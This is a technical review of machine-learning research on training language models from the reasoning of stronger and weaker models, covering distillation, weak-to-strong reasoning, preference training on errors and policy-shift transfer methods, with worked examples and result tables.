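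With a large k, a model can also succeed by lucky guessing, which the researchers tried to rule out by reading the base and reinforcement-learning models' solutions to the hardest problems. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Still, it is good evidence that a stronger model's reasoning can widen the range of problems a weaker one can solve. It doesn't contradict the learnability gap, because the student was above 3B and specialised in mathematics, and both factors reduced the gap in Li and colleagues' experiments. Yue and colleagues also compared distillation only with the base model and with reinforcement learning, so the same student might have learned as much or more from a less capable model.

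Training smaller models on stronger models' reasoning remains standard practice, and two 2026 papers describe it that way while noting its limits. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) notes that small students learn better from short solutions and don't always gain from learning from the strongest model. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that students can pick up the stronger model's habit of reasoning for longer than necessary. These warnings apply more to training on a fixed set of the stronger model's text than to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the solutions itself.

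### Length, step size and style

A stronger model's solution can be hard for a weaker model to learn from because it is too long, leaves out steps the weaker model needs, or is written in too unfamiliar a style. Most experiments change at least two of these factors at once.

Ren and colleagues' comparison between full solutions and write-ups comes closest to isolating the effect of **length**. The problems, the source and the final write-up are the same in both datasets, but the full solutions also include the thinking part. The 1.7B student did no better after training on the full solutions than on the write-ups alone, and its responses to MATH problems were about twelve times as long. But the thinking part also contains all the exploration and checking, so the comparison can't show whether the student would have learned those habits from shorter examples. Li and colleagues' comparison isolates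 length less well because its long and short solutions come from different models.

Simply cutting the reasoning short does not solve the problem. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned to carry out tasks on websites from a stronger model's recorded actions and reasoning. The reasoning came in blocks of about 1,000 characters.

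| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| **Complete** | 41.5% |
| **None** | 33.6% |
| **Cut at 500 characters per block** | 31.0% |
| **Cut at 250 characters per block** | 26.8% |

The student trained on truncated reasoning probably learned to stop mid-thought. These reasoning blocks were also far shorter than the solutions that were too long for the 1.7B student, so the result doesn't show that a very small student would benefit from training on reasoning thousands of tokens long.

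For **step size**, the most relevant experiment is Li and colleagues' comparison of large and small source models, since both write fairly short solutions in a similar style. In one example, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480. The 72B model writes 128 = 2⁷ in one line, while the 3B model divides by 2 seven times and writes out each result. But in another example, the 72B model takes the longer route, squaring an equation that the 3B model solves with a simple substitution. Li and colleagues didn't measure step size, and the losses were small, so this is weak evidence that large steps cause the harm.

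The work on web tasks offers some indirect support. When the source model was given a larger thinking budget, the student trained on the resulting data completed only 24.4% of tasks instead of 41.5%. The source's visible reasoning did not get longer. The researchers suspect that the source did more of its thinking in hidden reasoning and wrote down only a summary, which would leave bigger gaps for the student to fill.

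Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mainly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This shows that students adopt the style of the source's reasoning, but not that the style makes them worse. *TraceForge* (2026) tests that more directly by replacing the source's reasoning with reasoning written in the style of the student's own model family. The student's score rose by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+, two programming tests. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the first gain amounts to about six of them, but the second held at every checkpoint. Rewriting can also change the length of the reasoning and the size of its steps, so style may not explain all of the improvement.

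Training on solutions from an unfamiliar model did not consistently hurt a larger student. When Ren and colleagues trained their 8B student on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-32B, which is from the student's own family, the student scored higher on MATH (92.8 against 90.1) and programming (42.1 against 31.0) but lower on AIME (40.0 against 47.7). They did not run this comparison with their 1.7B student, for which style might matter more.

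### Whether weaker models can follow the reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weaker model that only reads it. They collected reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, from twelve models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then gave a weaker model, with either 1B or 3.8B parameters, the question and the opening part of a correct trace, and had it finish the problem. Their legibility score, which they call first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy across opening parts of increasing length.

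The most accurate source, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh out of twelve for legibility, while OpenReasoning-32B solved 58% and ranked second. The reported correlation between a source's accuracy and its legibility is −0.39, which is weak evidence that more accurate models are generally less legible. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for legibility, and the correlation between the twelve models' overall accuracy and legibility ranks is only about −0.17.

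Legibility seems to depend mostly on the source of the reasoning rather than on the model reading it. The two weaker models ranked the sources very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, and a more capable 7B model largely agreed with them. If strong models' reasoning were especially hard for the weakest models to follow, the rankings should have differed more.

Longer traces were more legible, with a correlation of 0.68, although small students learn badly from long solutions. Both findings can hold because reading a long trace is easier than producing one. A model that continues another model's reasoning benefits from the work already in the trace, and Roytburg and colleagues allowed it only 1,024 tokens to finish. A trained student has to write thousands of tokens from the beginning and can get lost or stuck in a loop at any point.

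Legibility is therefore an uncertain guide to which data to train on. The legibility ranking is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result that all five of their students did better on data from QwQ-32B, which ranked fourth, than on data from GPT-OSS-120B. But Magistral-Small ranked last, and their 7B student did almost equally well on its data and on DeepSeek-R1's.

Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. On mathematics problems, the traces that a weak judge flagged as wrong were more often wrong when they came from a more legible source. The correlation was 0.90 for errors that the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for the sources' own errors. On graduate-level science questions, legibility had no such benefit after they accounted for length. A weak judge can recheck a fully written-out calculation, but clear writing helps it little when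 it doesn't know the facts needed to check a claim.

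## When a weaker model's solutions improve a stronger one

In RISE, GPT-3.5 corrected the weaker model's attempts. Other researchers have trained stronger students on complete solutions that a weaker model wrote alone, and the students often improved a lot. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the weaker model's reasoning, because some came from using an answer key to remove bad solutions, some from the larger number of solutions, and some from abilities the student already had.

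### Three cheap solutions for the price of one

The best-known comparison between training a model on a weaker model's solutions and training it on its own is an August 2024 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They generated solutions with two Google models, Gemma2-9B and the stronger Gemma2-27B, then trained each model on both its own solutions and the other's. They also trained a third student, the older Gemma-7B.

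They gave both sources the same computing budget, a method known as compute-matched sampling. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. If it writes S solutions to each of n problems, with an average length of L tokens, the total cost is n × S × L × 2P. If n, L and the total cost are the same for both models,

S_weak / S_strong = P_strong / P_weak = 27 / 9 = 3

At the low budget, the 9B model generated three solutions to each problem and the 27B model generated one. At the high budget, they generated thirty and ten, respectively. Because of the extra attempts, the 9B model's data included at least one correct solution to more of the problems (higher coverage) and more distinct correct solutions per problem (higher diversity).

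| Advantage of the 9B model's data | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage, MATH** | 11% | 6% |
| **Coverage, GSM8K** | 8% | 1% |
| **Diversity, MATH** | 86% | 125% |
| **Diversity, GSM8K** | 134% | 158% |

The disadvantage of the 9B model's data was its higher rate of false positives, by 7% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. In one example, the problem was to find the probability that three dice show numbers whose product is 180. The only possibility is 5 × 6 × 6, which can occur in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. The model chose 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, listed three of their six orders and also got 1/72. Students don't seem to have picked up more of this faulty reasoning from the 9B model's data, since Gemini 1.5 Pro found about as many false positives in their solutions whichever source they were trained on.

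The next table shows the percentage increase in each student's score from training on the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's.

| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-7B** | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| **Gemma2-9B** | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| **Gemma2-27B** | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

These are relative gains, so 5.8% on a score of 40% would be only 2.3 points. The MATH test has 500 problems, and the difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single entry is strong evidence. The 9B model's data was ahead or level in all twelve comparisons, which is more persuasive, although the comparisons aren't independent.

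As in RISE, the weaker model's data was better for both the weaker and the stronger student, which is mainly a source effect. Resemblance to the student's own solutions can't explain it, because the 9B student would then have gained the most from the 9B model's data, but it gained the least on MATH. The 27B student's advantage from the weaker model's data nearly disappeared on Functional MATH, a version of the test with altered problems, while the other two students kept theirs.

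### Equal numbers of solutions

The result reversed when each model generated one solution per problem, with students trained on the 9B model's data doing worse than those trained on the 27B model's. The 27B student therefore did better when trained on its own solutions than on an equal number from the weaker model. RISE also used one rollout per problem from each source, but there the weaker model's data was better.

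Even this comparison doesn't show that the 27B model wrote better solutions, because the filter removed more of the 9B model's solutions. The 9B model answered only 27% of the MATH problems correctly in a single attempt, so its students trained on fewer solutions, probably to easier problems.

Bansal and colleagues also separated the effects of coverage and diversity. They sampled thirty solutions per problem from the 9B model and trained students on three datasets: all the correct solutions, one correct solution for each solved problem, and the correct solutions from a single attempt at each problem. Students trained on the first dataset did best and those trained on the last did worst, so they benefited both from additional problems and from additional solutions to the same problem.

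The 9B model's advantage also depended on filtering solutions with the answer key. Without filtering, more than 65% of each model's solutions were wrong, and students did slightly better on the 27B model's data even though the 9B model had supplied three times as many solutions. The result was the same when a language model did the filtering. The experiment therefore supports using solutions from a model that takes less compute to run when a reliable verifier can remove the wrong ones. It does not support the idea that a stronger model learns more from each of a weaker model's solutions.

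The gains were much larger with two commercial sources. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost about a thirty-fifth as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so on the same budget it wrote 35 solutions for every one of Pro's. Students trained on Flash's solutions scored 10.9% to 31.6% higher than those trained on Pro's. But both Gemini models were far more accurate than the Gemma models, so this was ordinary distillation from a strong model that happened to be the cheaper of the two. On programming problems, neither Gemma source was consistently better.

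### Weak-to-strong reasoning

In W2SR (weak-to-strong reasoning), a method from Yuan and colleagues, the weaker source writes only one solution to each of the harder MATH training problems, always choosing the most probable next token. The student then trains on either all the solutions, only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but only the sources had already been through reinforcement learning on MATH problems.

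The 7B student, a version that specialises in mathematics, solved 60.2% of the MATH test problems before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. W2SR gave these results:

| Source | Source's own score | Student, all solutions | Student, correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5B** | 32.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| **1.5B** | 59.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

With the 1.5B model's correct solutions, the student almost matched the result of its own reinforcement learning. The Reasoning Gap Recovered, the measure defined earlier, is

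(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 94.3%

The measure works well here because the source and the untrained student had nearly the same score. Starting the calculation from the student's 60.2 instead of the source's score gives 94.0%. For the 0.5B model's unfiltered solutions, which made the student worse, the same change moves the result from 41% to −41%.

The 1.5B source is much smaller than the student and much less accurate after reinforcement learning, but it was only 1.2 points behind the student's starting score. The 0.5B source was 28 points behind, and its correct solutions still raised the student's score by 9 points, about three standard errors. This is better evidence that a student can benefit from a source well below its own level. The gain depended on using the answer key to select correct solutions, since the student got worse without it.

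Yuan and colleagues report that training the 7B student on the 1.5B model's correct solutions took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. But W2SR needs a weaker model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning, although this takes less compute for a smaller model. Later work, discussed in the next section, directly compares W2SR with methods that transfer what the weaker model learned instead of its solutions.

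### Learning from wrong answers

Students also improved when they trained only on solutions with wrong answers. This table gives their average scores on five mathematics and science tests.

| Student and source | Before | Wrong only | All | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B student, 1.5B source** | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| **14B student, 7B source** | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| **32B student, 14B source** | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

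In Yuan and colleagues' table, the 7B student scored 1.8 points lower with the wrong solutions than with all the solutions, although they write that it did better. Only the 14B student did better with the wrong solutions, by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Every student did best with correct solutions, but wrong ones still produced 65% to 83% of the gain from correct ones.

A solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly good reasoning. One printed problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, each contained in the next, that use only the numbers from 1 to 10. In a sequence of n sets, each number can first appear in any of the n sets or in none, so there are (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences of that length. The weak source worked this out and added the last digits of 2¹⁰ through 11¹⁰. Its only mistake was taking the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of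 5, which made its final answer 0 when the correct answer was also 5.

Before training on the weaker model's solutions, the student gave each number only three options, regardless of n. It wrote a short program to calculate 3¹⁰, then wrote the program's output itself. After training, it wrote 984 tokens instead of 307 and reached the right answer. It had seen many examples of how to set out such a calculation, and it could do the arithmetic better than the weaker model.

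### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Wrong solutions can't have taught the students the right answers to those problems. They may have taught some correct intermediate steps, but much of the improvement was probably elicitation, with the student learning to write out its reasoning in full and give a usable answer. The 7B student's average response grew from 883 tokens before training to 1,546 after training on the 1.5B source's solutions, compared with 1,122 after reinforcement learning.

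The scores on individual tests support this explanation. The 7B student's average rose by 13.1 points after training on wrong solutions, and two of the five tests accounted for 9.2 of those points. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, its score rose from 14.1%, well below the level of guessing, to 35.9%, although it had trained only on mathematics. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, its score rose from 13.6% to 37.9%.

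The student also gained from a source with no reinforcement learning. Without it, the 32B model scored 60.4 on MATH, practically the same as the 7B student. Training on all of this model's solutions raised the student to 67.2, compared with 71.2 after training on the 1.5B model's unfiltered solutions. So 7 of the 11 points the student gained from the 1.5B model's solutions didn't require a source that had reinforcement learning or was more accurate than the student.

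Other experiments have brought out reasoning with very little data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors and produced a strong reasoning model. Its explanation is that the model must already have had the ability. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) altered the solutions used to train the same model. Changing digits or final answers did little harm, but inserting, deleting or shuffling steps did a lot, so the model needed examples of well-organised reasoning more than it needed correct results.

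In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a limit to how much bad reasoning a student model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, could tolerate in its training data. They had the stronger Gemma-2-27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false claims, then mixed these with solutions that had reached the right answer. Because the source was stronger than the student, their work tests the effect of wrong answers rather than weak sources.

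| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | MATH score |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 23% |
| **25%** | 18% |
| **50%** | 14% |
| **75%** | 12% |
| **100%** | 8% |

The student had scored 12% before training, so training on worthless reasoning in the right format made it worse. When it trained on the source's ordinary mistakes, it scored 19%. Chandra and colleagues read ten of those mistaken solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed.

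Correctness also mattered more when the students had little existing ability for training to bring out. Chandra and colleagues tested three models on the number game Countdown, which none of them could play without examples. The models scored 16% to 21% after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. On GSM8K, wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones for two of the models, while the third, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained little from either. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), however, a Llama student trained only on reasoning with incorrect answers did significantly worse on reading-comprehension questions than one trained on reasoning with correct answers.

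### Why Qwen models are a delicate test

All of Yuan and colleagues' student models are Qwen2.5 models, which are unusually good at mathematics before any training of this kind. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the MATH test problems, while Gemma-2-2B solved 12% and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B solved 13%. Further training on MATH solutions helped Qwen very little, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that it had already been trained heavily on such problems. An improvement on these tests may therefore show only that a student model has started to use abilities it already had.

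Even the starting score is uncertain, since the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 3.9% of the MATH problems in Ren and colleagues' experiment. If the two teams used the same model, differences in the prompt and testing procedure changed its score by 49 points. The same training could look like a huge success or a failure, depending on which baseline is used.

Yuan and colleagues could have addressed this problem by also training each student on its own solutions. If the 7B student reached about 79 on MATH that way, it wouldn't need the weaker model's solutions. If it stayed close to 60, those solutions must have contained something the student seldom wrote itself. A student's own solutions can be better training data than another model's. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned considerably more from their own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

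### The weaker model's solutions against the student's own

An earlier experiment did include this comparison, with a student from another family. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, trained Llama2-70B on GSM8K problems without an answer key. They first trained three smaller models on worked solutions to half the problems, then had them solve the other half. The 70B student also solved those problems, with four examples by a smaller model in its prompt. The researchers kept only the problems for which the two models gave the same answer, since an answer that two models reach separately is more likely to be right.

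One copy of the student then trained on the smaller model's solutions, and another trained on the student's own solutions. Both copies trained on the same problems with the same final answers, so this is a cleaner comparison than any other in this section.

| Source | Source's accuracy | Student with four examples, untrained | Student trained on source's solutions | Student trained on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
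| **Gemma-2B** | 25.2 | 56.5 | 42.9 | 59.2 |
| **Llama2-7B** | 33.8 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 59.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

The student scored 16.3 and 8.0 points higher when trained on its own solutions than when trained on those of the two weakest sources. Its score was practically the same when it was trained on solutions from Mistral, whose accuracy was close to its own. Yang, Ma and Liu also report that on MATH, the student scored 4.8 points higher with its own solutions than with Gemma's, while the differences for the other two sources were small enough to be due to chance.

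OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the steps and found no errors in 73.1% of Gemma's selected solutions and 73.8% of the student's own, so more mistakes in the weaker models' reasoning can't explain the large gap on GSM8K. Yang, Ma and Liu suggest that the student learned more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself. Qu and colleagues gave the same explanation for the RISE method.

This experiment also shows that whether training appears to help can depend on the baseline. The 70B student solved 18.4% of the problems with no examples in the prompt, and training on Gemma's solutions raised that by 24.5 points to 42.9%. But without any training, the student solved 56.5% when the prompt included four of Gemma's solutions, some of them possibly wrong. That is 13.6 points higher than its score after training.

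In a later test in the same work, on a set of very hard problems called OlympicArena, Llama3-70B scored 12.8% after training on solutions by the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct and 9.6% after training on its own. But the smaller model was more accurate on this test. It had been trained to follow instructions and scored 11.8%, while the 70B model without that training scored 8.6% when given examples. The test has only 313 problems, so the difference of ten solved problems could also be due to chance.

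Keeping only the most reliable solutions also removes the hard questions. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct as the weak source. They had it answer each question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers agreed most often. Stricter filtering made the answers more accurate, but the average difficulty of the MATH problems, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.48 to 2.66 when all ten answers had to agree.

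Shi and colleagues then had the trained student answer the discarded questions, which its supervisor couldn't solve, and added the student's most consistent answers to the data. With filtering alone, Llama 3 70B's score on GSM8K rose from 75.2 to 80.3. Adding the student's answers raised it to 81.5, although that further gain is small enough to be chance.

### Using the weaker model's errors as examples to avoid

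Ordinary fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write everything in its training data, including the mistakes. In preference training, the student sees two answers to the same question, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A simple version of the objective is to increase

log p_θ(chosen answer | question) − log p_θ(rejected answer | question)

The student can therefore learn from a weaker model's error without learning to repeat it. Yang, Ma and Liu used this as their second stage, again without an answer key:

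1. The student from the first stage, which had trained on both its own and the weaker model's selected solutions, answers each question ten times.
2. If at least six of the ten answers agree, the researchers treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, they discard the question.
3. If the weaker model gave a different answer, its solution becomes the rejected one, and one of the student's majority solutions becomes the chosen one.
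4. If the weaker model gave the same answer, its solution becomes the chosen one, and one of the student's minority solutions becomes the rejected one.

In one example, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weaker model overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15, while the student answered 25. Training on this pair discourages the student from making the same mistake.

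Two versions of preference training, called DPO and ORPO, gave these GSM8K scores:

| Weaker model | After first stage | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2B** | 56.0 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| **Llama2-7B** | 62.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |

With Mistral and ORPO, the student scored slightly above the 72.0 it reached when trained on correct worked solutions from the dataset. On MATH, DPO lowered the scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points and ORPO raised them by 1.0 to 2.2, but all of these changes could be due to chance.

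The weaker model's answers seem to have been necessary. When the researchers built all the pairs from the student's own majority and minority answers, DPO lowered its score by 0.2 points, compared with a 3.6-point gain when the pairs included answers from Llama2-7B. They tried this with only one of the weaker models. The student's own pairs probably failed to help because training it to prefer its majority answers mostly reinforces what it already does. The weaker model makes mistakes the student might not produce in ten attempts, and the student can often recognise them because its own answers differ.

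*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly, without checking which answers were right. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and its average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when they trained it to prefer the 3B model's answers instead, and to 62.7 when they fine-tuned it on its own answers alone. The gain is small, but the preferred answers were no better than what the 8B model could already write.

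A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and it made almost every word a heading. The model had learned from the comparison to use more headings, and it used far more than either example contained.

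Both answers in a preference pair can also come from models other than the student. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer Qwen2.5-3B's answers to Qwen2.5-1.5B's. The student's average over eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as with a dataset built by much stronger models (63.0). But the 3B model was better than the student at some tasks. It averaged 57.5 and scored 63.1 on MATH, compared with the student's 31.2. In a stricter test, the student learned to prefer Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to a 0.5B model's. The 1.5B model was about 10 points behind the student on GSM8K, but the student's score still rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

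Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better source and the worse source each match the correct classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. Training the student to prefer the better source's labels can improve it if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how far the training pushes the student towards the errors it already makes. It is usually close to zero when there are many dimensions, so a difference in quality between the two sources is enough to improve the student, even if both sources are worse than the student. Models from the same family may share more of their errors than this suggests.

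The proof doesn't guarantee that the method works for language models. When Geng and colleagues trained the 8B student to prefer answers from a 72B model over those from a 32B or 14B model, the student got worse. They suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the student's own that it learned to avoid good behaviour.

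## Transferring what a weaker model learned instead of its answers

Most students in the previous section trained on solutions a weaker model had written. These solutions contain what the weaker model learned in its own training, but also its habits and limits. In 2026, several research groups tried to pass on only what the weaker model had learned. In most of their methods, the student writes the solutions and the weaker model only supplies token probabilities.

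### Why copying has a ceiling

As the DAgger argument recommends, on-policy distillation trains the student on its own solutions. At every point sₜ, the student π_θ learns to match the next-token probabilities of the source model π_T by minimising

L(θ) = average over the student's solutions of Σₜ KL(π_θ(· | sₜ) ‖ π_T(· | sₜ))

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all possible next tokens v, measures how much two distributions differ.

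KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The student with the lowest possible loss is therefore an exact copy of the source model. If the student is already better than the source, training makes it worse. When Feng and colleagues trained a 7B student to copy a 1.5B model, the student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the 1.5B model's 51.3.

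The ceiling does no harm while the student is well below it. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the student, with its thinking mode (long reasoning before an answer) turned off. On-policy distillation from a 4B model raised the student's average score on four mathematics competitions from 17.0 to 46.5, just under the 4B model's own 48.8.

Fine-tuning on a source's unfiltered solutions has the same ceiling. Filtering with an answer key restricts the target to the source's correct solutions, which helps explain how Yuan and colleagues' students could outperform their sources.

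### The policy shift

To isolate what a weaker model learned, researchers compare it with itself. Let π_ref be the model before its reinforcement learning and π_T the same model afterwards. The policy shift for a solution y to problem x is

Δ(y | x) = log π_T(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

A solution's shift is positive if training made the solution more likely and negative if training made it less likely. The shift is the sum of the shifts for the solution's tokens, so each token gets its own value.

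Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, and A begins the best approach to the problem.

| Next token | Weak model before | Weak model after | Shift | Student | Student after copying | Student after adding the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10% | 20% | +0.69 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| **B** | 80% | 70% | −0.13 | 50% | 70% | 33% |
| **C** | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 7% |

The weak model learned to choose A twice as often, but it still chooses A less often than the student does, so copying the weak model would halve the student's probability of choosing A. Adding the shift multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the weak model's probability after training to its probability before (2, 0.875 and 1). Rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives A a probability of 60%.

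Feng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for treating the shift as a reward. Suppose that the weak model's training maximised its average reward r minus β times its KL from the starting model. The best possible result is

π_T(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives Δ(y | x) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x). Since Z is the same for every solution to a given problem, ranking solutions by their shift is the same as ranking them by their reward. This is exact only if training reached the optimum, which real runs don't. Park and colleagues trained their weak models without any KL penalty, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them.

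### Direct-OPD uses the shift as a reward

Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, maximises

average of Δ(y | x) over the student's solutions − α · KL(student ‖ student before training)

The second term keeps the student close to its starting point. Each update has four steps:

1. The student writes the beginning of a solution, usually up to about 2,000 tokens.
2. At each position, the method takes the student's 16 most probable next tokens.
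3. The two versions of the weak model score those tokens, and the difference between their log-probabilities is each token's reward.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive reward and lowers it for those with a negative one, with more weight on tokens the student already considers likely.

The student needs no answer key, because the weak model's training has already used one. In the main experiment, reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5B model from 28.5 to 51.3 on the 2024 AIME. Its shift improved three students, two of which were already better than the 1.5B model:

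| Student | AIME 2024: before | AIME 2024: after | AIME 2025: before | AIME 2025: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| **R1-Distill-7B** | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

A gain of 6 points is only about two AIME problems, but all six results are in the same direction. The 7B student here is the same one that got worse when it copied this 1.5B model.

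The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 processors, not counting the weak model's own training. Feng and colleagues report that 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B student. Training the small model and transferring its shift therefore took about half the computation of training the 7B student directly for the same number of steps, and the student scored higher.

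The reward becomes unreliable where both versions of the weak model assign low probability to the student's text. Training on the first 6,000 tokens of each solution instead of the first 2,000 moved a student further in the direction of the shift but lowered its score from 48.8 to 45.6. A higher average reward also didn't reliably mean better accuracy.

### W2S-OPD builds a better model to copy

Yu and colleagues keep the copying but change the model that the student copies. Their method, W2S-OPD, works with logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. It adds the weak model's change in logits to those of a frozen copy of the untrained student:

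proxy teacher = softmax(z_student + α(z_after − z_before))

The softmax function turns the result into probabilities. The student then trains by on-policy distillation from this "proxy teacher", which exists only as a calculation. The last column of the table with tokens A, B and C shows the proxy teacher's probabilities for α = 1.

If we consider each token separately, Direct-OPD has the same ideal result, with 1/α in place of α. In theory, the two methods differ mainly in how they reach that result and how much of the shift they add.

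In the experiment where plain on-policy distillation reached 46.5, W2S-OPD reached 51.8, above the 4B source's 48.8. On three programming tests, it raised the student from 57.6 to 60.9, slightly below the source's 61.5. The 4B model had scored 14.9 in mathematics before its reinforcement learning. After it, the model was far more accurate than the untrained student, though smaller.

Yu and colleagues also tested sources that were less accurate than the student. They used the difference between an untrained 4B model, which scored 14.9, and a 0.6B model, which scored 1.7, rather than the difference between one model before and after training. The 8B student still improved from 17.0 to 23.0. This is better evidence that a student can learn from weaker models, but almost half of the gain came from one of the four competitions, and the test included no other trained student for comparison.

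Some of these large gains may come from eliciting ability the student already had. Yu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 21.6% of the 2024 AIME problems with its thinking mode off. Feng and colleagues, who apparently left it on, measured 72.5%. Training that leads such a student to reason at greater length could therefore raise its score a lot without teaching it any new mathematics.

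### OPRD rescales the student's own updates

Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD give the student only what the weak model learned about the task. On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), from Park and colleagues, instead uses the shift to speed up the student's own reinforcement learning.

That reinforcement learning is a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The student makes eight attempts at a problem, and each attempt's advantage A is its reward minus the average for the eight. For a token yₜ in an attempt, the gradient is

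g = A · ∇_z log π_θ(yₜ | sₜ)

This is a list of numbers, one per possible token, for how much the update should raise or lower each logit z. OPRD changes it as follows:

1. It takes the weak model's change in logits, subtracts the average change, and scales the result to length 1. This is the direction d.
2. It calculates u = d · g, which is positive if the student's update agrees with the weak model's shift and negative if it opposes it.
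3. It replaces g with g̃ = g + λud, where λ is usually 0.5.

For a two-dimensional example, take two perpendicular directions in the space of logits, with g = (5, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Then u = 3, and g splits into (1.8, 2.4) along the shift and (3.2, −2.4) at right angles to it. OPRD multiplies the part along the shift by 1.5 and leaves the other part alone:

g̃ = (2.7, 3.6) + (3.2, −2.4) = (5.9, 1.2)

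If the verifier favours the opposite update, g = (−5, 0), the result is (−5.9, −1.2), so OPRD also strengthens updates that lead away from the weak model. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a student adding 252, 504 and 1,260 was about to write the total, 2,016, in one step. The weak model's shift favoured adding the first two numbers in a separate step. Both routes give the right answer, and OPRD would have strengthened the student's shorter one if the solution was rewarded.

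A stationary point is where the gradient is zero, so training stops changing the model. OPRD preserves these points because the two parts of g̃ are at right angles and can't cancel each other. If g̃ is zero, both parts must be zero, and so must g. If g is zero, there is nothing to amplify, so g̃ is zero too. A method that added the shift itself would keep pushing the student towards the weak model's preferences even after the verifier's gradient reached zero.

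Park and colleagues prove this for the logits of a fixed solution, but not for the model's parameters, which all tokens share. Suppose two tokens have gradients (5, 0) and (−5, 0), which cancel in the parameters. If d is (0.6, 0.8) at the first token and (0, 1) at the second, OPRD turns the gradients into (5.9, 1.2) and (−5, 0), which no longer cancel. The weak model can therefore still have some influence on where training ends.

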